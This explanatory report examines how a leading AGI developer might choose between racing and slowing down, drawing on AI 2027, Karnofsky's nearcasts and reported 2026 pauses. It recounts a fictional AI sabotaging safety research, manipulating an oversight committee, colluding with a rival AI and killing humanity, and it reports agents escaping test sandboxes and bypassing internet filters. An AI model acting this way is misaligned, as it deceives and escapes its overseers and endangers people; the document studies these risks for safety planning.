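# Scenario analysis of the first AGI developer's strategic decisions

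## What must the first AGI developer decide, and what is a branching scenario?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all said they aim to build it. The leading developer, the company or project that comes closest to AGI or reaches it first, may have to choose between continuing at full speed and giving up some of its lead to work on safety, while governments and rivals decide how to respond. Because this has never happened before, analysts write scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how events could go. Some scenarios branch into separate stories at the point where someone has to make a decision.

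### A company three months ahead

Suppose a company has a three-month lead, meaning that a rival would need three months to reach its present capability. The company's newest AI system does most of its research, including the research that goes into the next system. Each improved system can then do better research, which speeds up further improvement. The very fast progress that results is called an intelligence explosion. If it continues far enough, it leads to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

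Researchers then test the system by adding random noise to copies of it. The noise should, if anything, make the system worse, but its performance on some of the safety research improves. One explanation is that the system has been secretly sabotaging that work and the noise disrupts the sabotage. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intend, so a system that did this would be misaligned. The example is adapted from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional American company whose Chinese rival is two months behind.

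The company knows that the system is very capable and that the test result is strange. It has an estimate of where its rivals stood when it last had good information. It does not know whether the system is misaligned. As Kokotajlo and colleagues explain, developers train these systems instead of programming them, so nobody can read a system's goals directly. More training might make the bad behaviour disappear, but that would be equally consistent with the system becoming honest and with it becoming better at lying. The company also does not know how long a proper investigation would take, whether spies have already cut its lead, or whether a rival with the same warning would stop. The suspect system does most of the research, so it would also do much of the research into whether it is safe.

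The company does not control the decision alone. Its government can attach conditions to contracts, put officials in management or nationalise the project, though it will rely on the company for much of what it knows about the system. A rival state can try to steal the system, sabotage it, or offer a treaty. Staff can circulate an internal memo and, if that fails, leak it to a newspaper.

Rival companies play a more ambiguous role. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the journalist Jasmine Sun in her interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025) that he noticed a pattern while writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI. Once one company pulls ahead, those a few months behind have an incentive to make a fuss about safety and demand regulation. Their warnings could be both self-serving and correct, and a government would have trouble telling how self-serving and how correct they were.

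The choice is serious because of two possible outcomes. One is a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals gain lasting control over humanity. The other is power concentration, in which a few people gain lasting control through AI systems that obey them. Solving alignment removes only the first danger. *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario from Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, describes the second as a tiny group, or possibly one person, effectively controlling the world's only army of superintelligences for some months.

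### Why being first might matter, and why it might not

A three-month lead may matter more during an intelligence explosion than in most industries because AI would improve so quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speed with a "progress multiplier", the ratio of how fast a company improves its AI methods to how fast it would without AI help. With a multiplier of 10, a company makes about as much progress in three months as it would otherwise make in two and a half years. A rival with the same multiplier is still three months behind, but the gap in capability during those months is much larger.

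Such a difference might give what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a much wider audience. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons, and fears what authoritarian states would do with it.

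For some years after 1945, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. In the newsletter essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale recalls that several American hawks wanted to strike before the Soviet Union caught up, and that Eisenhower balked at the number of people this would kill. So a state can hold something close to a decisive advantage and decline to use it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom doubts that an AI system would show the same restraint, because many of the things that hold humans back do not apply to artificial systems. People, for instance, dislike staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. If he is right, the advantage is most dangerous in the case that the odd test result points to.

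There are good reasons to doubt that a company with a three-month lead would get such an advantage. The idea dates from a time when many people expected AI to go from human level to strong superintelligence within hours or weeks. Pimpale thinks that today's methods imply months or years, in which case several projects may accelerate together without any of them getting far ahead. A wonder weapon would also require electricity, physical experiments, factories and soldiers who can use it, and secrets tend to leak. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that an advantage depends on the opposition, so a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be useless now. The company's opponents would have AI three months behind its own, which would make them much harder to defeat than the world of today.

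The threat of nuclear retaliation is a further obstacle to gaining a decisive advantage. Nuclear deterrence works as long as a country's leaders are able and willing to strike back, their weapons survive the first attack, and the blow would hurt the attacker in a way it cares about. Pimpale argues that a decisive advantage has to break at least one of these conditions. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, counts an advantage as decisive only if AI can undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by greatly improving missile defence or shutting down military sites.

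Of these objections, the physical ones seem strongest when the lead is only three months. Intelligence can greatly shorten the time needed to design a missile shield, but building it still takes time. However, some routes to an advantage, especially cyberattack, need little more than computers. And if a rival state believes that the company is about to give its home government world domination, the rival has a strong reason to sabotage the company's data centres first, even if the belief is wrong.

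Being first could also matter because it gives the developer more time. Aschenbrenner holds that every month of lead counts for safety, since the risks are greatest in a tight race. CFG likewise expects a large lead to leave more room for alignment work and make it easier for governments to intervene. But it reserves the term "clear front-runner" for a developer at least a year ahead, and the company in the example leads by three months.

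### The parts of a branching scenario

Analysts writing a branching scenario must say what happens next, not just discuss the situation in general terms. The scenario begins from shared premises, which here are the company, its AI system, the test result and the rival three months behind. The story divides at the branch point, perhaps in the meeting where the executives hear about the test. The deciding actor may be the chief executive, the board, a president, or a committee with company and government members. In some scenarios, the branch point is an event such as a theft instead of a decision. Each branch follows one possibility forward, including how everyone else reacts. The ending is the state of the world when the branch finishes.

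The branches share premises so that they can be compared. If both start with the same company, the same lead and the same warning, a difference between the endings ought to come from the choice. In practice it also comes from what the writers decide will happen afterwards. Kokotajlo and colleagues openly say that they first wrote the ending in which the company races on, because it seemed the most plausible to them. Then they went back to the branch point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. Because they chose the second branch's ending in advance, it describes how things could go well after a slowdown and does not estimate what usually follows one.

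CFG's *The future of AI* instead offers five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. CFG derived them from combinations of nine conditions, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research and whether the major powers sign a binding safety agreement. Two scenarios can therefore differ in several ways at once. The scenarios suit an official who wants to know whether a law would still make sense in very different worlds, but they are less helpful for isolating the effect of one company's decision.

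Scenarios can also be predictive or prescriptive. A predictive scenario depicts what its writers think could well happen. *AI 2027*, whose stated goal is accuracy, is one example. A prescriptive scenario depicts a course that its writers recommend, along with the effects they expect. In *AI 2040*, which is prescriptive, the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project does not expect governments to carry out this plan, but it presents the later events as predictions of what would follow if they did. Critics can therefore challenge those predictions by arguing that the agreement would collapse within a year, but not by arguing that the two countries would never sign it, even though that may well be true.

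### Forecasts, plans, exercises and fiction

Readers often mistake a scenario for a point forecast, which gives a single date or probability. This happened to *AI 2027* more than most because its title contains a year. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. They added a note saying so seven months after publication. A scenario needs a date, and each added detail makes the whole scenario less probable. Kokotajlo told Sun that the chance of events following *AI 2027* exactly is extremely small, and that it shows one path through a branching tree of futures.

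A plan sets out what somebody ought to do, but a scenario must also describe how rivals, voters and foreign governments would respond. The AI Futures Project therefore tests a policy proposal by trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which it succeeds, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. It believes that most AI policy proposals fail this test. Few people apply it, perhaps because they don't enjoy finding holes in their own favourite policies.

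In a tabletop exercise, people play companies, governments or AI systems and make decisions turn by turn, so no single author controls the result. Exercises often supply material for scenarios. The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 exercises, and Kokotajlo told Sun that a player in one asked whether very capable AI could design a reliable lie detector, which the team had not been thinking about. With lie detectors in the game, two presidents could test each other's officials for treaty violations. One of them also began testing his own people for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The team used the exercises for inspiration but wrote its scenario from scratch.

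Critics dispute the boundary between scenario forecasts and fiction most. Kokotajlo encountered it at a workshop run by AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts AI progress, where the organisers asked everyone to write a story about the future. Some participants wrote dated timelines that started from the present. Others invented a character and described a day in her life in 2035 with an AI husband. Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or prove a point, and that it is dangerous to learn from because its writers are not even trying to represent reality correctly. A scenario forecast is an honest, researched attempt to guess what will happen.

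This distinction depends on the author's intention, which a reader cannot inspect. Intention is hard to infer from *AI 2027*, because the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Dates are a better guide, because readers can check a dated scenario against events, which they can't do with a story about a day in the life of a woman with an AI husband. Two people who have each written a dated scenario can find the point at which their stories diverge and, when that date arrives, see who was right.

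### Where the method comes from

Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force, spent much of the 1950s working out how a nuclear war might start and continue. He borrowed the word "scenario" from the film business. *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with Anthony Wiener, defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. *AI 2027* fits that definition.

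Shell's planners brought the technique into business. In the early 1970s, a team under Pierre Wack gave the oil company's managers several possible futures to consider, including one in which oil-exporting countries raised prices sharply. Prices did surge after October 1973, and the episode made Shell famous for scenario planning. Much of the story comes from Shell's own planners, so it is weak evidence that the method works. Wack also aimed more to change managers' assumptions than to predict the oil price. His scenarios depended largely on events outside the company's control. The scenarios about a leading AI developer are closer to Kahn's, which depended on what the actors chose to do. Both traditions are still in use, and CFG took ideas for its own scenarios from a RAND study of emerging technology and from Shell's 2025 energy scenarios.

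In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and chose ten that might help AGI companies with catastrophic risks from AI. They define AGI more loosely, as AI that equals or beats humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Scenario analysis is one of three techniques on their list for identifying risks. A company first develops possible futures, reasoning forward from the present, and then searches each of them for dangers. Koessler and Schuett recommend scenario analysis, but less strongly than three others on the list, including the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining expert judgments.

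Koessler and Schuett say all of this will be obvious to risk managers in other industries, and they warn that the ten techniques together are not enough for catastrophic risks from AI. They also want companies to set up procedures so that the results influence decisions. This may be the hardest part for the company with the odd test result, since its executives would have to weigh a scenario written months earlier against the pressure of a rival who is catching up now.

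## What can a leading developer do with its lead, and what have leaders done?

Besides racing on or stopping, the executives who hear about the odd test result can release the new system or keep it inside the company, publish what they learn about safety, make deals with rivals, involve the government, and use the AI itself for defence or safety research. The company can combine most of these options, and a longer lead makes nearly all of them easier.

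### A company with time to spare

Holden Karnofsky worked through most of this list in 2022, when he helped to run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He now works at Anthropic, as he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His method, nearcasting, is to ask what people should do if transformative AI (roughly, AI that could automate most scientific and technological progress) arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. The name is a play on nowcasting, which for an election means estimating who would win if people voted today. That is easier than predicting who will win in November.

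Karnofsky chose nearcasting because good advice for one future is often bad advice for another. For example, helping a careful company move faster makes sense if a reckless one is close behind but does harm if no one is. A nearcast fixes the circumstances, which makes a definite answer possible. It also focuses on the case where people would have the least time to think once events began. Analysts can repeat the exercise every few years to see how their advice changes. The drawback is that if transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks like today's, the change must be very sudden, whereas Karnofsky expected it to be more gradual.

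His nearcasts centre on an imagined company, Magma, a name he borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year by rewarding a system for behaviour that people approve of across many tasks. It can also hold back for six months to two years, at least twice as long as a three-month lead would allow, with little chance that a rival will release something comparable in the meantime.

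Magma must weigh "action risk", the danger that it causes a catastrophe by building a powerful system with goals it didn't intend, against "inaction risk", the danger that it holds back and somebody less careful causes one. Until Magma has a system that is both powerful and reliably aligned, Karnofsky wants it to concentrate on alignment, guard against theft, seek deals with other companies and publish evidence about the risk. Once it has such a system, the main threat comes from other people's AI, and Magma can use its own for protection. If that protection works, the remaining danger is that people misuse AI that obeys them.

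Karnofsky gives Magma a partner, an international agency that monitors AI projects and pushes for dangerous ones to change or shut down. He assumes that both mean well and trust each other, which he admits is optimistic. A company with a three-month lead and no such agency would have much the same options but would find each one harder to carry out.

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), by the safety researcher Josh Clymer, sets out priorities for an AI company. The company should scale up aggressively until its AI meaningfully speeds up AI research. Until then, most of its safety effort should go into preparation, such as warning others about the risks, tightening security and getting ready to have AI do safety research. Clymer sees three ways for the company to leave the race. It can build AI systems trustworthy enough to replace its human researchers, help bring about a long coordinated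 pause, or stop developing the most capable AI.

### Racing on or burning the lead

Continuing to race preserves the company's position but leaves it fully exposed to action risk. The usual justification is that a rival's system would be more dangerous. Karnofsky accepts that this could, as a last resort, justify deploying a system with a real chance of causing catastrophe. But he sets a high bar, because people making this comparison will be inclined to think the world is better off with them in the lead. The rival's executives could reach the opposite conclusion, since neither company can see the other's safety tests.

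A less desperate argument for speed is that if careful developers have the best systems, they also attract the most customers and money, and can use those systems to build the next ones. Clymer's advice to scale first depends on something like this. The advice only works if the company does stop or slow down later, when the pressure to continue will be greater.

A leading developer can burn its lead, which means giving up some or all of it by slowing down for safety work. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes this option as "Plan C". In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says that this gains a few months at most if the United States insists on staying ahead of China, which he thinks is probably too little. In an earlier interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described the *AI 2027* ending in which developers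 pause by themselves at the last minute as a "terrifying path".

Kokotajlo gives several reasons. A misaligned system may hide its goals, so the company lacks the quick feedback that engineers normally use to find mistakes. There may also be several changes of method and many training runs between today's AI and superintelligence, and the company might have to stop and start over at more than one of them. Safer designs may be less efficient, too. Current systems do much of their reasoning in readable text. Kokotajlo imagines a system that passes its thoughts along in a form nobody can read and is perhaps five times as efficient. A company that stayed with readable text would then need five times the computing power, or more time.

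Other people who take the problem seriously think companies can solve it as they go, or with a delay of a few months. The difference matters because almost any leader can spare a month for extra work, but no leader acting alone can spare three years. Kokotajlo guesses that the work will take more than a year, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research.

However, the lead may last longer than simple subtraction suggests. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese developers learn much from American ones by following their public choices, training on their models' answers and, he assumes, spying. When the leader slows down, there is less to copy. If the company in the example runs at half speed for six months, a rival that keeps going at full speed will draw level at the end. But if half of the rival's progress comes from copying, and that half slows along with the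 leader, the company keeps a lead worth a month and a half of normal progress. The share of progress that comes from copying is only an illustration here, and the real share is hard to measure because much of the copying is secret. The argument is weaker for a rival with strong research of its own, such as another American company.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that extra months are worth most late in an intelligence explosion, when going too fast is most dangerous and the AI is clever enough to help with safety work. A company that slows down early may have no lead left by then. But the later months are also the hardest to give up, because each one contains much more progress. Sometimes the company needs a more specific response than taking extra time. For example, if its staff catch a model trying to make its successor loyal to it, they should first withdraw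 that model.

### Who gets the system, and who gets the findings

If the company keeps its new system internal, rivals cannot train on its answers and criminals cannot use it. But the company gives up revenue, and the public may not learn how far AI has advanced. The danger of power concentration grows as public knowledge falls further behind. If the company's own researchers use the system and it is misaligned, it could still do a lot of damage by sabotaging safety work or training the next system to share its goals.

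The AI Futures Project proposes a regulation that would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. Customers would then usually get a new model before the company's researchers did. A company could also adopt the rule voluntarily, but it would give up more and more research speed as its newest models became better researchers.

Secrecy does little good if a rival can steal the system. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American AI companies. If he is right, the company could withhold its system from customers for safety's sake while a foreign state had a copy. Karnofsky and Clymer both put security near the top of their lists, and security is one of the few options that make sense whether the company later races or slows down.

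Releasing a system brings in money and, if the system is aligned, some protection. Karnofsky points out that safe AI used throughout the economy would compete with dangerous AI, making it harder for reckless developers, or perhaps a rogue system itself, to earn money and gain influence. Releasing a system for this reason requires confidence that it is safe, which the company with the odd test result doesn't have. Companies can also release a system but restrict some of its abilities. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model.

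Publishing safety findings seems to require the least sacrifice from a leading developer. For example, the company can show other developers that a system manipulated its supervisors, or tell them which training methods reduced the problem. Even a careless rival might then fix the same problem in its own systems. But information about making AI safe overlaps with information about making it powerful, and a frightening demonstration also reveals what the system can do. Karnofsky therefore recommends sharing the more sensitive findings only with careful developers. He does not say who should decide which developers are careful. A company that decides for itself will be tempted to leave out its closest competitor, even though the safety of that competitor's systems may matter most.

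Outsiders have trouble even telling which research is for safety. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to set aside some computing power for safety research and publish what they do with it. A company that secretly used this share to improve its products would fund the work alone and give its competitors the results. But companies would also avoid using the share to test their newest methods, which safety researchers most need to test.

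### Deals with rivals and help from governments

A deal could reduce the pressure to race. Magma might share information with a competitor, merge with it or give it shares, so that it gains from Magma's success. Karnofsky expects such deals to become easier once it is clear who is ahead. In 2022, companies had very different ideas about who would matter in the end, and a company that expects to win has little reason to accept a minority share. But a clear lead also makes the leader less dependent on a deal. Competition law could be another obstacle, since regulators are suspicious of rivals who agree to release products more slowly.

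Deals with Chinese developers would need governments' support. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, America defends its advantage in computing power, and in the other, Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic prefers the first and argues that it also offers the best chance of engaging with China on safety. This preference also suits its business, because it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to hold back. Kokotajlo partly disagrees with Anthropic. He thinks American controls on chip exports have probably made cooperation less likely, in part because smuggling leaves the Chinese government unable to account for its own chips. But he expects China to become more interested in a deal if it realises it cannot catch up.

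Calling in the government gives the company a way to make everyone else slow down too, which it cannot do alone, but it also loses some control over what happens next. At the extreme, Karnofsky considers governments stopping dangerous projects with cyberattacks or the threat of military force. He worries that an official who hears the warning might conclude that their own country should deploy the most advanced AI before its rivals do. To reduce that risk, he wants companies to know in advance whom they would approach and to have earned those people's trust.

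The AI Futures Project's proposals include a less drastic measure, in which companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. That would leave 5% for making AI more capable. Kokotajlo suggests a milder version, with 80% for customers and 20% for research and training, which he guesses would slow American progress by a quarter to a half.

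The group gives illustrative figures, not measurements, for how much such rules might reduce the risk. In its example, assessors put the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed, and at about 40% if the United States regulates them while staying ahead of China. With three companies at the frontier, that works out at roughly a 1% risk per company per month. The group compares this with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. The group favours slowing down, but even what it hopes to achieve without China would leave an enormous risk.

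Some of the pressure for government action comes from inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP wants the government to use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance. The employees' call shows that many people close to the work want a way to slow down, but not that any of their employers would slow down first.

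### Putting the AI to work

A company with an advanced system can use it to make the world harder to attack. The system could find and repair software flaws before a hostile AI exploits them, or search for signs that such an AI is active. Whether this works depends on how hard defence is compared with attack. Karnofsky warns that dangerous AI might do catastrophic damage even when safe AI has several times its resources. Kokotajlo is fairly relaxed about most misuse by criminals and terrorists, since their opponents will have more money and better AI, but he worries about biological weapons because one well-made pathogen could defeat a much larger effort to stop it.

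Safety research may be the best use of the lead. Kokotajlo thinks a few years might be enough if a billion AI researchers, each as good as a human expert and thinking 100 times as fast, worked honestly on alignment. That condition may not hold, since the company in the example suspects its system of sabotaging alignment research.

Karnofsky has suggested some ways around this. Researchers might learn to read a system's internal workings well enough to tell when it is lying. They could also restrict what a system knows or how far ahead it plans, or have several systems check each other's work. In the early 2020s, he gave about even odds that basic methods for reading a system's internals would work in time if transformative AI was less than a decade away. Testing any of these methods takes effort and uses time the company also needs for other work. An AI that can do safety research can usually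 also make AI more powerful, so the company still has to choose which work to give it.

### Would a leader give up part of its lead?

Many scenarios have a branch in which the leader slows down. Kokotajlo asked about 100 people, roughly 40% of them from frontier companies, to vote by show of hands on how large the lead would be and how much of it the leader would give up for safety. They typically expected a three-month lead, of which the leader would give up a third, or one month. There seems to be no published record of the vote, so it is an anecdote. The voters could see each other's hands, were probably more worried than colleagues who don't attend such events, and mostly did not work at frontier companies. They were also guessing what a chief executive would do under pressure that nobody has yet experienced. If they are right, the leader will spend far less time on safety than Kokotajlo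 thinks necessary.

Companies' written promises should be better evidence. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it would judge for itself whether a rival qualified. In October 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic, Google and others. Kokotajlo gives even odds that companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, so if he is roughly right, some company may soon meet the two-year condition. The promise would give a leader more room to slow down when OpenAI is behind, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to slowing down when it is ahead.

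Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if it was in the lead. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows from inaction risk, since a pause that only puts a less careful company in front may leave everyone worse off. But it also means Anthropic expects to continue in a close race, where the danger is greatest. Anthropic would decide whether a three-month lead is significant.

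OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training within six months of the change, which the newsletter Transformer had covered under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned run of this training until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

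Anthropic also stopped some work. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India gives this sequence in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents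 probed US government websites.

These pauses are evidence that a frontier company will stop expensive work for safety reasons, which some sceptics doubted. But they differ from the choice in the scenarios. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and OpenAI could hardly continue the same training before it understood how they had got out. A business that finds a dangerous fault in its factory also stops the machines. The August pause was short, and there is no sign that it allowed a rival to overtake OpenAI. The company in the example has only an ambiguous test result, no victim and no public scandal, and its rival will catch up if it stops for three months.

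The case of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of the model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This time OpenAI held back a finished product, just after a competitor had passed it on at least one public ranking. On 7 September, GPT-6 Astra was tied with an Anthropic model at the top of Artificial Analysis's index of AI models, with 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

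Even so, it is hard to tell how much OpenAI sacrificed. Public rankings don't include unreleased models, and OpenAI could keep learning from a model it doesn't sell. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product and a legal risk, so OpenAI could have made the same decision for commercial reasons. A stronger test would be a case where a company withheld a system customers wanted, because of a warning only its own staff had seen, while a rival overtook it.

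Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that companies shouldn't have to make that choice alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Evaluators could make a later slowdown easier to trust, but a developer that admits them gives up little or none of its lead. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, which is consistent with Amodei's proposal because he had not offered to slow down alone.

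Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His position is that each company can stop when its own model has a problem. That may be enough for a fault that a company can find and fix in a few weeks. If the work takes longer, Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down together only until Meta, Google or a Chinese developer catches up, unless governments make the others slow down too.

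## How does AI 2027 depict the choice between racing and slowing down?

In *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, a committee of ten company leaders and government officials votes on whether America's leading developer should keep using an AI system that may be working against it. The story splits into two endings at this vote. If the committee continues, AI kills everyone in 2030. If it slows down, humanity survives and prospers, but a very small group may end up in control. The vote explains only part of this difference, because each ending also depends on a long series of later decisions and accidents.

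### From Agent-1 to the vote

The fictional company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of other companies and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, with each system helping to build the next. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research on AI methods 50% faster. In January 2027, Agent-2 brings it to three times the normal speed. Agent-3 arrives in March and codes as well as the best human engineers, but much faster. By June, OpenBrain is working at ten times the normal speed. In September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and OpenBrain makes about a year of progress every week.

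In 2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI research around DeepCent, its leading developer. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power then, so its leaders consider stealing a model from OpenBrain. Their spies can probably copy a complete model only once before OpenBrain tightens its security, so China must choose between taking Agent-1 immediately and waiting for a better model. It waits, and steals Agent-2 in February 2027. Using an insider's login details, hackers copy the model in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

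The theft keeps DeepCent in the race, but in August it is still two months behind OpenBrain. DeepCent's AI multiplies its research speed by 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain's. China is interested in an arms control treaty, but American diplomats don't take up the idea, and the White House mostly wants to extend the American lead.

OpenBrain has meanwhile made its systems much harder to supervise. Agent-3 no longer has to reason in text and instead uses "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people can't read and that might carry over 1,000 times as much information. Agent-3 is then supposed to monitor Agent-4, whose neuralese it can't follow either. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if AI systems still reasoned in mostly honest English at this stage, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic. The decision to adopt neuralese in March may therefore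 matter as much as the vote in October.

The case against Agent-4 begins with the odd test result from the start of this report, in which added noise improved its safety research. Probes that look inside the system for activity associated with topics such as deception and takeover also keep raising alarms. OpenBrain's researchers have also built deliberately misaligned models and found that the company's methods would not reliably detect or cure scheming. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and the deliberately misaligned models show only that OpenBrain could miss the problem. AI 2027 tells readers that Agent-4 is misaligned and wants to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself, but the committee has only circumstantial evidence of this.

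In October, someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House also fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. It considers replacing the chief executive, backs off when employees protest, and sets up the Oversight Committee instead.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They had earlier proposed going back to Agent-3 and having it design a more transparent system, even if it was less capable. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is just two months behind. They think a pause would lose America its lead unless it attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise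 in which the company gives Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring but continues at almost full speed.

The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one branch and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides would change the outcome. Those who vote to slow down respond to public pressure and their own fear of misalignment, but both are present in the other branch too, and AI 2027 doesn't explain why two members would switch. The two branches work well for comparing the consequences of each choice, but they give no reason to expect a real committee to vote either way.

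### If the committee votes to continue

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, including a little retraining, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 is still misaligned and is now more careful. It designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Weaker AI monitors catch some of its lies, and the safety team writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores.

In November, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally after some debate about whether it is safe. Agent-5 is very good at office politics, and it makes sure the committee sees encouraging evidence but nothing that would make the committee stop. The committee then gives Agent-5 more freedom.

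Around the same time, China's General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, because DeepCent has fallen three months behind and he fears both American power and misaligned AI. Most Americans want their government to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

Until the end of 2027, people still have some chance of keeping control. After that, senior officials depend on Agent-5's advice, and the armed forces give it a growing role because it warns them of terrifying Chinese weapons. China's AI, DeepCent-2, gives the same warning about America. It is also misaligned and has secretly made a deal with Agent-5. In 2029, the two governments agree to replace both systems with Consensus-1, which they believe will serve both countries but which actually serves the two AI systems that designed it.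 By 2030, Consensus-1 needs the land people live on for its factories, and it kills them with biological weapons.

This ending could still have been avoided after the vote to continue. OpenBrain could have refused to use Agent-5 in November, the committee could have kept it under tight restrictions, and the President could have accepted China's offer. Each of these decisions was harder than the vote, since Agent-5 increasingly controlled what the decision-makers knew. The six votes to continue in October were not enough to doom humanity, because the ending also requires some bad luck outside the committee's control. Agent-4 has to succeed where OpenBrain failed, by building a more capable AI that shares its goals, and China's AI has to be willing to betray China.

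### If the committee votes to slow down

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory its copies use to communicate, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. The researchers isolate older copies of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions about its work, and the copies contradict each other. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read an AI system's internals and was hiding this so that it could control its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down, and it doesn't resist.

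The replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so people can read its plans. It speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By January 2028, about three months after the vote, researchers have used Safer-1 to find a training method that produces an aligned system, Safer-2.

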